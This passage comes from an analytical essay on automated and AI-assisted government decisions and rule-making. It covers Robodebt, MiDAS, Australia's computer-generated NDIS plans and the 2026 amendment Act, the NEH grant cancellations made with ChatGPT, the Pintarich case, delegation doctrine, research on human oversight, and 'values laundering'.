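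A few general instructions caused most of the harm from Robodebt and MiDAS: divide annual income by 26, spread wages over the quarter, and treat silence as guilt. Australia's parliament had never enacted the first, and federal officials disallowed the second once they looked at it. In effect, both agencies had made bad rules and applied them through hundreds of thousands of individual decisions. A single error could therefore harm many people, although a mistake in a case decision is usually expected to harm only one.

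Neither system used AI in the current sense. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". So we can't use the two cases to predict how accurately a language model would decide claims, or assume that 85% of its decisions would be reversed. We also can't use them to estimate how often automated systems fail, because people study Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal for how badly they went wrong, and systems that pay the right pensions don't prompt public inquiries.

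A shared instruction can turn one mistake into hundreds of thousands, whatever technology carries it out. A language model might have avoided some of the errors. It could have detected from a claimant's payslips that she worked for only half the year, or taken into account an explanation that didn't fit a multiple-choice form. But no model can work out fortnightly wages from an annual total. If the agency had told it to average the total across fortnights anyway, a model that followed instructions well would have done so in every case.

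The older failures are still relevant because the technology behind them is still in use. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) states that relatively simple rules-based systems make most of the federal government's automated decisions.

Automation is now moving toward decisions that such systems couldn't make. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), criticized a bill that would let Australia's disability insurance scheme automate decisions involving discretion, such as how much support a person needs. They argue that this is more dangerous than automating a calculation because there is no single right answer. The lack of a right answer also makes a shared error harder to recognize. People with irregular earnings can see what is wrong with dividing by 26, but if a model consistently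 gives slightly too little weight to fatigue, applicants have no formula to object to.

If Australia had published its formula as a proposed rule, casual workers and students could have explained the problem before the first debt notice went out. Their objections might not have been enough, since critics were attacking the averaging by the end of 2016 and the government kept using it for almost three more years.

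## Can the people affected find out and challenge the result?

To challenge a case decision, a person has to know that the agency made it and why. They also need an appeal body with the power to change it, and enough time, health and help to appeal. A person with a good case can lose if any one of these is missing. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, posted its fraud questions to an online account that one woman no longer followed closely, so the agency never received her honest answers.

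The content of a rule generally seems easier to challenge than a case decision, because agencies publish rules and US courts expect reasons for them. This advantage is smaller when people want to challenge how the agency arrived at the rule, and AI could make that process harder to discover.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how much procedure the government owes someone before it stops their benefits. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency reviewed his medical reports and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed part of it but sent nothing new, and the payments stopped. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, and received the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled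 him to a hearing beforehand.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It weighed what a claimant stands to lose against what an extra safeguard would cost the government, taking into account how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much the safeguard would help. It considered the risk of error fairly low because disability decisions rest mostly on written medical reports. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure.

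Suppose the AI in the disability scheme refuses 40,000 of its 100,000 claims, and an official could phone each refused claimant before the refusal takes effect. At $100 a call, this would cost $4 million. If the calls corrected 5% of the refusals, 2,000 people would each keep $10,000 a year, a total of $20 million a year. Courts don't weigh costs and benefits this mechanically, but an agency can estimate the numbers by trying the calls on 1,000 random refusals. AI also makes some safeguards cheaper. For example, a language model can write individual reasons for every refusal. The *Mathews* test should therefore require more from an automated agency than it did from the agency that dealt with Eldridge.

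The reasons also have to be of some use to the claimant. Under EU data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the credit company had to explain concisely and intelligibly which of the customer's data it had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would decide what the customer could see.

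The same law applies to public bodies. It covers decisions made without real human involvement, so an official's signature doesn't necessarily exempt an agency's decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit company SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

The Court's suggestion suits language models well. The agency can change one fact in the file and rerun the model several times to allow for random variation, rather than trust the model's own explanation of a refusal. If adding a specialist's letter turns the refusal into a grant, the claimant knows what to send. If changing the evidence about her bad days never changes the result, she has found a de facto rule that they don't count, and she can argue that the rule is unlawful.

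### Australia's computer-generated budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). Each participant has a plan with a budget. Software already helps draft these plans, but staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) can amend the drafts.

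That is due to change. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reports on a new process that NDIA managers described to several hundred staff in Queensland in November 2025. An assessor interviews the participant, using the I-CAN needs-assessment tool and a questionnaire about their circumstances. The assessor checks the information with the participant, and a computer then generates the budget. An official can accept the assessment or ask for another one, but can't alter the budget. One director stressed that the result is "not a recommendation". Another senior manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence.

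The NDIA told Lyons that this "is not an automated system", because trained assessors conduct the interviews. In a submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) replied that a human's involvement makes a system less automated only if that human has real power over the outcome. They are right about the budget, because officials control what goes into the calculation but may not alter the amount it produces.

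The agency does have a case for the change. It expects fewer human errors and more consistent plans. Participants would also no longer have to pay for medical reports, a requirement that presumably favors people who can afford good ones. Van Toorn (2025) accepts in *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* that a more automated process may be adequate in clear-cut cases, but she worries about people whose disabilities are complex or fluctuating, like the claimants with bad days in the disability example.

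Participants may also lose much of their right to appeal. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, can currently change an NDIS plan itself. Managers told staff that, according to the agency's legal advice, the tribunal would only be able to order the NDIA to do another assessment. In People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, twelve disability organizations asked the agency to publish any such advice. Brennan and colleagues quote a government fact sheet from January 2026 that describes the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", which would mean the assessment isn't itself a reviewable decision.

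A new assessment can correct errors in the old one, but not a shortfall caused by the method used to set the budget. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the budget comes from applying a method in the scheme's general rules to the participant's assessment. Suppose the assessor records that a man needs help with showering three times a week, when he needs it every day. Another assessment could fix that. But if the method provides too little money for daily help, every new assessment will leave him with the same shortfall. The law expressly allows the method to set an amount below the actual cost of a support, and to cap that amount.

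His complaint is then really about a rule, although he learned of it through a decision on his own case. The published rules may not contain everything he needs, either, because the method can draw on NDIA documents such as price lists, which the agency can update without making a new rule. The agency has to publish these documents, but he will need to work out which version applied to him.

### What the Australian Parliament passed

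Alongside these plans, the government introduced a bill in May 2026 to let computer programs make NDIS decisions, including those that require exercising discretion, making an "evaluative judgement" or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

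The law limits this power. Before a program can exercise discretion, the agency's chief executive must publish a list of objective circumstances and the answer that always follows from each. The department's example is a program that approves cheap equipment if it is on a pre-approved list and fits the participant's plan. If a case doesn't match any of the listed circumstances, it goes to a person. This effectively turns discretion into a written rule before the software applies it. Under this law, an agency couldn't have a language model make an open-ended judgment on a whole file, though it might use one to check whether a listed circumstance exists.

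The Act lists the provisions the agency may automate. They mainly cover payment claims (the agency processes over 660,000 a day) and the grouping of supports in existing plans. The new budget process isn't on the list because the department hadn't settled how automation would work there, but the minister can add it.

| What critics objected to | The law as passed |
|---|---|
| Programs may exercise discretion | They may, but only under published criteria |
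| The public had too little information about how automation would work | The agency must publish proposed criteria seven days before making them, an amendment from July |
| The minister can extend automation to other decisions | The minister still can, but Parliament can overturn it |
| Only the chief executive can replace a wrong automated decision | No change |
| Claimants get no explanation of automated decisions | Where the law already requires a notice, it must state that a program took the action, but the new provisions add no duty to explain why |
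| Participants would lose review rights | The department says the rights are unchanged, and an independent review will examine appeals in 2029 |

*Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes the July amendments. The Senate made further changes in August, but none of those listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

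The department's assurance about review rights and what managers told staff can both be true. People have the same right to appeal an automated decision as a human one, but the limit on the tribunal comes from the law's method for calculating budgets, not from the new power to automate. The limit could therefore apply even if the minister never adds budgets to the list. The new budgets start on 1 April 2027 instead of mid-2026, and NDIA's *Scheme Actuary Presentation* sets a goal of first testing the process on up to 10,000 participants.

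Leaving corrections to the chief executive is hard to defend. If one in 10,000 of the daily payment claims went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 cases a day to consider. Brennan and colleagues note that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. Santow and Sacher write in their UTS article that in other areas, such as visas, officials use such override powers only in highly exceptional circumstances. The department replies that this power is in addition to ordinary appeals. That helps where an appeal exists, but the Act doesn't create one where the law had none.

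A decision also stays valid if the agency forgets to mention that a program made it. The department reasons, sensibly, that a clerical slip shouldn't cast doubt on thousands of payments. But a participant who doesn't know that a program rejected her claim has less reason to suspect that it wrongly rejected other claims too.

### How often appeals succeed

The tribunal's figures show what participants could lose. In July 2026, 70% of NDIS reviews ended with a change to the agency's decision, compared with 34% across all the tribunal's work, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026). The NDIS figure was 72% for plans and 63% for access to the scheme. A year earlier, the overall NDIS figure was 78%, according to the tribunal's *ART Caseload 2025 26* (2025). Brennan and colleagues, citing the tribunal's annual report, give 73% for the whole year to June 2025.

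This doesn't mean that 70% of NDIA decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, they often bring new evidence, and the count includes settlements. Participants brought 7,132 cases in the year to June 2025, roughly one for every hundred people in the scheme. The parties in *Mathews* similarly argued over reversal rates, which ranged from 58.6% when counting certain appealed decisions to 3.3% when counting all decisions. Even so, because most appeals lead to a change, limiting what the tribunal can do will probably leave many people with worse plans.

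Appealing is also slow and difficult. In July 2026, the typical NDIS case had taken 31 weeks, and 7,032 cases were still waiting. National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* reports that about 18% of appellants have legal representation.

Appeals are worst at fixing a mistake that affects many people. Suppose the disability model refuses all 4,000 claimants with bad days, 10% of them appeal, and 70% of those win. The tribunal corrects 280 decisions and leaves 3,720 people without the benefit. Unless someone compares the cases, each corrected decision will look like an isolated mistake.

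### What a court can ask about a rule

Claimants with bad days would be better off if the same policy were in a published rule. A charity could object before it took effect, and one lawsuit could settle the matter for all 4,000. The charity is also more likely than a sick claimant to have a lawyer.

US courts look closely at an agency's reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal highway safety agency had scrapped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, arguing that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that the agency's decision was arbitrary because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

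This kind of review works fairly well whether a person or an AI wrote the rule. If a draft lowers the walking threshold to 150 meters without addressing obvious alternatives, a judge can see the omission. The decision also applies to repeals, so an agency that deleted a regulation only because a tool like SweetREX found that no statute required it would have trouble defending the repeal in court.

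The advantage is smaller for benefit rules, which the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment. If the agency doesn't consult voluntarily, the charity may first hear of the rule when it takes effect, and the court may have a much smaller record to examine.

### Undisclosed AI drafting

AI-written text can pass for human writing, so reading a rule doesn't reveal whether AI wrote it. Dooling argues, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that this blocks a type of legal challenge. To argue that an agency used AI improperly, a challenger has to know which rule it used AI on, and agencies don't disclose this for particular rules.

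A challenger can't easily force an agency to disclose how it used AI. Courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is good evidence that they didn't (the "presumption of regularity"). The Supreme Court held in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) that when officials have made formal findings, judges need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning them about how they decided. In those cases, a challenger needs evidence of improper AI use before a court will have officials questioned about it.

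Case decisions can be more transparent than rules. The NDIA must tell a participant when a program rejected her claim, if the law already entitles her to a notice. US agencies don't tell the public when a program drafts a regulation.

Dooling thinks AI destroys the public's assumption that agencies control the writing of their rules, which contractors had already weakened. One could reply that authorship doesn't matter if the reasons are sound, and she acknowledges that the public has never known which official wrote a paragraph or whether a lobbyist supplied it. But she thinks that was perhaps acceptable as long as people could assume the agency was in control.

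Her argument is strongest when the AI makes a policy choice. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with rule-making but considers policy decisions "human terrain". If an official asks for a draft walking test and the model picks 150 meters, the published rule will look the same as if the agency had debated the number for a year. A court could still strike down the rule for poor reasoning, but the court would be assessing a deliberation that may never have happened.

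### Reasons written after the choice

Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, so government lawyers can't add better ones at trial. That protects people less if a language model can write convincing reasons in minutes, before the rule comes out. For example, an official might choose 150 meters to save money and then ask a model for a medical justification. The model could find real studies and write a careful preamble around them. The record would be complete and the reasons would be given on time, even though the official's actual reason was to save money.

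Even before AI, officials sometimes got caught inventing reasons for decisions they had already made. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and then looked for a reason. The Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived.

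The challengers won largely because they had obtained internal documents and testimony. For an AI-drafted rule, the most revealing document might be the prompt. The US Department of Transportation's new policy is to delete prompts after seven days, so the prompt requesting a medical justification could be deleted before anyone sues.

Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, told a panel covered by Government Executive that judges may be unable to tell whether an agency reasoned properly if nobody knows how its AI reached a result. This matters more when the agency uses the output as evidence than when it uses AI for drafting, since a judge can assess a written argument without knowing how the model produced it. For example, if an AI estimates that a new threshold would disqualify 5,000 people and the agency can't show where the number came from, the court can't check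 a key step in the agency's reasoning.

### When AI sorts the comments

A court can also overturn a rule because the agency ignored a significant objection. At the same panel, Jonathan Walter, who works on policy at the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, feared agencies might use AI to discard the comments they dislike. He pointed to DOGE staff who asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programs. Officials could just as easily tell a model to skip every comment that mentions race.

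Some omissions would be easy to find. Agencies generally publish both the comments and their own replies, so a doctor who wrote that walking tests are misleading can look for the reply. If there isn't one, she has grounds for complaint and perhaps for a lawsuit. A claimant whose medical letter the AI overlooked is usually in a weaker position, because a refusal letter may not discuss each piece of evidence.

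A badly sorted comment is harder to spot than a missing one. Suppose the software files the doctor's letter with 3,000 others under "opposes stricter limits", and the agency answers the whole group with a paragraph about costs. The letter appears to have been answered, but nobody has addressed its medical point. Deliberate filtering would also be hard to prove from one unanswered letter. But outsiders could sort the published comments with their own software and check whether the agency had consistently ignored one subject.

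### More rules than anyone can read

Public review also depends on people having time to read the rules. Suppose a disability charity has two analysts, each working 1,800 hours a year, and needs 40 hours to study and comment on a proposed rule. It can cover 90 rules a year, so if the agency proposes 30, the charity can read them all. If 5% of rules have a serious defect and the charity catches half of the defects in the rules it reads, an average of 0.75 defective rules a year get through.

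Now suppose AI lets the agency propose 300 rules a year. About 15 will be defective. The charity will read four or five of those, and roughly 13 of the 15 will still be issued. The agency will issue ten times as many rules as before but seventeen times as many defective ones, even though its drafting is no worse.

The danger is smaller if the charity can tell which rules are important and reads those first. Other groups will comment too, and an AI could help them all read faster. But judges would also face more lawsuits. An agency that is "flooding the zone", as the Transportation Department's general counsel put it, could get weak rules past reviewers who would have stopped them if they had come one at a time.

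### Checks that only mass decisions allow

An agency can review a large number of case decisions by sampling them, which it can't do with a single eligibility rule. It can have experienced officials decide 1,000 random claims again and use the results to estimate the model's error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will usually be within about one and a half percentage points.

Such a check can reveal problems that no claimant could see. The model in the earlier example is wrong on 4% of common conditions but 24% of rare ones. About 50 of the 1,000 claims in the sample will involve rare conditions, and the officials should find around 12 errors among them, compared with the two they would expect at the rate for common conditions. Someone with a rare illness knows only that the agency refused her claim, and even if she wins her appeal, she won't learn that the model is wrong about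 rare conditions six times as often as common ones.

Brennan and colleagues cite an example of such totals from Australia, where the national auditor examined the system that calculates age pensions. The auditor estimated that, in the three years to June 2024, the system had underpaid some people by a total of A$1.33 billion and overpaid others by A$3.67 billion. Pensioners appealing one at a time would have been very unlikely to discover errors on that scale.

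Sampling could also help when there are too many rules to study each one. An agency that issues 300 a year could have experts study 30 chosen at random and estimate how many of the rest are defective. The experts still wouldn't know which ones, though, and a single bad rule can do a lot of harm.

Statistical checks can't replace appeals, because a claimant can't tell from a 5% error rate whether her own case was decided wrongly. They also require access to case files, which agencies hold. A charity can read a published rule without permission, but it can't sample 1,000 disability decisions unless the agency or a court lets it see them.

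## Who answers for what the AI produced?

Someone who challenges a decision needs an official or an institution to answer for it. If an AI did part of the work, officials may be tempted to argue that the software decided, or that nobody did. Courts in the United States and Australia have heard these arguments and reached very different results.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds historical research, museums and archives. In April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the NEH had already awarded. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal court ruling of May 7, McMahon (2026) describes how the government chose which grants to cancel.

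NEH staff had rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other themes that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants. For each grant that staff had marked as unconnected to these themes, Fox pasted its short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain its answer "factually" in under 120 characters.

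Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted it. The phrase "relate at all" also sets a very low bar. ChatGPT labeled projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, publish the surviving laws of ancient Rome, and digitize old Boston Pops concerts as related to DEI, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. Fox and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications, though doing so might have helped them correct some of these answers.

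DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 Biden-era grants. It canceled 1,057 for their supposed connection to DEI and the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them.

By law, the NEH's chair has power over the agency's grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, didn't know Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. "It's your decision," he wrote to Fox. DOGE then drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled others.

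McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They punished grantees for viewpoints the government disliked, they discriminated by race, religion and sex, and DOGE had no legal power to make them. On discrimination, she pointed to ChatGPT's stated reasons. It had flagged a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre because the event affected Black civil rights, and Fox testified that he agreed.

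The government suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the government's excuse to that of a lawyer who blames AI for made-up citations in a brief. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

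The ruling doesn't prevent agencies from using language models to decide cases. DOGE would have lacked the power to cancel the grants even if Fox had read every application himself. If McDonald had run the same prompt and made the decisions, the objection about power would disappear, but the free speech and discrimination problems would remain. On McMahon's reasoning, an agency that adopts a model's answers can't then deny responsibility for them.

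Together, the cancellations applied a de facto rule, though each looked like a case decision. McMahon let the grantees sue as a group because DOGE had applied one policy to them all, and it didn't matter whether the DEI label fitted any particular grant. The policy didn't define DEI, so the definition came from ChatGPT, and apparently no official decided that Roman law should count as DEI.

Finding out who was responsible also took a lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record, and none of them mentioned generative AI. After the court ordered the government to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more.

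A federal appeals court is still considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS (2026), the scholarly council that brought the case, says the plaintiffs also have their own appeal about closed NEH offices and programs.

### The tax letter that wasn't a decision

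Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After discussing the debt with them both, an official entered some details into a computer template and didn't read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

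In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018) ruled two to one for the tax office. All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive that much. So there was no decision, and the tax office was free to make a less generous one. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

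Kerr, who dissented, thought this let an agency disown a letter that looked to everyone else like a decision. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, likewise thought the case raised doubts about whether traditional legal doctrines still suit the digital age.

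The American and Australian rulings are compatible, since DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers while the tax official never saw the wording of his letter. But together they give agencies a reason not to have officials read what the computer produces, because unread output may be easier to disown. Suppose the disability model sends out 60,000 letters granting benefits and no official reads them. The agency might later use the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning to argue that it never decided those claims. People who were refused benefits in the same way might have no decision to appeal.

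A court might well distinguish a system designed to decide claims from a letter template that went wrong. Legislatures can also settle the matter. Kerr cites Australia's business names law, which allows a computer program's decision to stand as the agency's own. Laws like this protect people only in the government programs they cover.

An agency would find it much harder to disown a rule than a case decision, because officials have to sign and publish the rule. But they can sign it without considering everything in it. If an AI's draft sets the walking threshold at 150 meters and no official considers the number, the agency head who signs the rule becomes responsible for a choice that nobody at the agency made.

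### Can an agency pass its power to an outsider?

American law limits how far officials can delegate their decisions. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and summarize it. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency can usually delegate decisions to its own staff but needs permission from Congress to delegate them to an outside body. Outsiders can still collect facts and give advice.

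The Supreme Court applied a similar distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company prepares the financial projections used to set the fees that phone companies pay into a subsidy fund. The Court allowed this because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which has the final say. The projections take effect if the Commission does not act within 14 days.

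A language model that only drafts would probably pass these tests. If it counts as an adviser, the agency may take its advice, and if it counts as a tool, the agency hasn't delegated anything to an outsider. Even under the Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini write most of a rule, an official would sign it. These limits are most likely to apply to an AI whose decisions no official may change, unless a statute allows the arrangement.

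Officials can't rely entirely on a signature, though. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" because other people had overruled him and he couldn't explain the choices made in his name. A court could ask whether the same is true of an agency head who signs an AI-drafted rule but can't explain the 150-meter threshold. The comparison is imperfect, since two people, not ChatGPT, took over McDonald's power. It's also harder to show that an agency head has lost control to a model, because a model can't refuse a request to change the draft.

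### Do officials correct the AI?

If the law relies on officials to check what an AI produces, it matters whether they correct its mistakes. The record of real agencies is discouraging. Poland's job centers used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz.

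A low override rate could also mean that the computer is usually right. Suppose the disability model gets 3,000 of 100,000 claims wrong and officials override 3,000 of its decisions. If they override exactly the 3,000 wrong decisions, no errors remain. If they pick at random, they will correct about 90 errors and overturn about 2,910 correct decisions, leaving about 5,820 people with the wrong result. The agency therefore needs to know which decisions its officials override as well as how many.

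Child protection staff in Allegheny County did fairly well by this standard. A technical fault sometimes made their screening tool display the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with other information they had about the family.

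Officials also don't necessarily trust a computer more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave advice to 1,345 Dutch civil servants, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the advice when told it came from an algorithm. But the experiment came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. It also only compared two sources of advice, so it doesn't show that officials would notice when either was wrong.

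Language models may be harder to check because they provide a persuasive explanation with each answer. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, to diagnose six invented patients with a language model's help. The doctors were free to ignore the model's advice. Those given sound advice averaged about 85%, while those given advice with deliberate errors for three of the patients averaged about 73%. The study was small and tested doctors rather than benefit officials, but it suggests that training and the freedom to disagree are not enough to ensure that people catch a model's errors.

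There is less evidence about people who approve AI drafts of rules. In the closest experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. When a writing assistant favored one side, both people's writing and their opinions in a later survey shifted toward that side. A lawyer who knows the subject well might be harder to sway. But if drafts influence officials in the same way, an official could sincerely agree with an AI's policy only because the AI suggested it.

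### Approving thousands of claims or one long rule

If ten officials share the 100,000 disability claims, each approves 10,000 a year. At a 3% error rate, 9,700 of those will be correct, so an official who stops checking carefully will rarely notice consequences. An agency head who approves one rule has more reason to check it carefully.

The rule raises a different problem because one signature covers hundreds of choices. A lawyer might check the agency's legal authority and an economist might check the cost estimate, each assuming that someone else chose the 150-meter threshold. The agency head, seeing both approvals, may assume the same. The more people share the work, the easier it is for everyone to overlook a choice.

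An agency can also measure how well its officials check claims by secretly adding, say, 200 files that the model got wrong and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch 120, or 60%, about 1,200 of the model's 3,000 errors are probably getting through. The agency can't calculate a catch rate like this for a single rule. It could plant a mistake in a draft, but whether the reviewers found it would reveal little about whether they had missed a questionable policy.

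Responsibility for rules and for case decisions also falls on different people. Congress can question an agency head about a rule, and voters can punish the president who appointed that person. Agency heads and presidents don't usually answer for a single refused claim, so the blame may fall on an official who had eleven minutes to check it. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

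Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that a nominal human check can do harm by making a faulty tool look legitimate and shifting responsibility away from those who chose to use it. This criticism applies best to claims offices that leave officials no time to disagree. An agency that gives officials an hour and the original medical file for each claim might get much better results, but it would lose much of the saving from using AI.

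### Values laundering

Values laundering means presenting a political choice as a technical result. For example, Fox asked ChatGPT for a "factual" answer about a contested political term that he hadn't defined. The answer went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", where it looked like a finding about the grant.

It can be much less obvious in a rule. Suppose the statute promises benefits to people with "seriously limited mobility", and an official asks an AI which walking threshold would produce the fewest mistakes. The AI estimates the following:

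| Threshold | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to walk 150 meters | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Unable to walk 200 meters | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

The 150-meter threshold produces fewer mistakes, so it looks like the correct answer. But adding the columns together assumes that wrongly refusing a disabled person is no worse than wrongly paying someone else. If a wrongful refusal is w times as bad, the harm from the two thresholds is equal when

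5,000w + 1,000 = 2,000w + 6,000

which gives w = 5/3. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad should therefore prefer 200 meters. No amount of medical data can settle the value of w. Even the estimates contain a judgment, because someone had to decide what "seriously limited" means before counting the mistakes.

Values laundering does more damage in rule-making because governments are supposed to make value choices openly when they write rules. An official who applies a 200-meter rule to a claimant doesn't normally have to choose w again. If the AI hides that choice in the rule, the public will argue about the medical estimates and overlook the political question. Values laundering can also occur in case decisions. The NEH cancellations were formally decisions about individual grants, and interpreting "reliably" in 4,000 disability claims also requires a model to choose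 how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

People laundered values long before AI. Economists have always had to decide what to count, and ministers have long commissioned reports that recommended what they already wanted. AI makes this easier and may launder values without anyone intending it. It could also make the value choice more visible if the official asks for the result at several values of w. The agency head would then have to choose one and defend it.

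### A right to a human decision, or a better one?

Some people argue that it is wrong for a machine to decide certain questions, however accurate it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. An official who refuses a disability claim might one day need to make one, but a model never will.

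Huq (2020) gave the idea its best-known name in *A Right to a Human Decision*, though he doesn't think a general right has a sound basis. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for properly reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to others, and concludes that none of these justifies a human decision in every case. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the disability scheme, for example, calibration would mean that about 70% of the claimants given a 70% chance of qualifying actually qualify.

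Coglianese goes further in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), where he and Kat Hefter argue that people might eventually have a right to the government's use of AI where it improves on human judgment. On this view, people are owed the better decision, whether a human or an AI makes it. Courts and the public were once suspicious of breathalyzers, radar speed detectors and DNA analysis, but came to expect them.

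That is persuasive for claims with a clear right answer. If officials got 8% of disability claims wrong and the model got 3% wrong, a right to a human decision would mean 5,000 more mistakes a year. Most claimants would presumably rather have the right result. If the reviewer had the time and power to change the decision, a right to ask for human review would satisfy many of the rest while adding far fewer mistakes.

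Huq's and Coglianese's proposals are hard to apply to rules. An agency can test whether predictions about claimants are calibrated, but it can't test a 150-meter threshold this way because the threshold isn't a prediction. The agency also can't show that 150 meters is better than 200 without first deciding how bad a wrongful refusal is. The argument from role reversal works at least as well for rules as for claims, because the people who write the disability rules may have to live under them.

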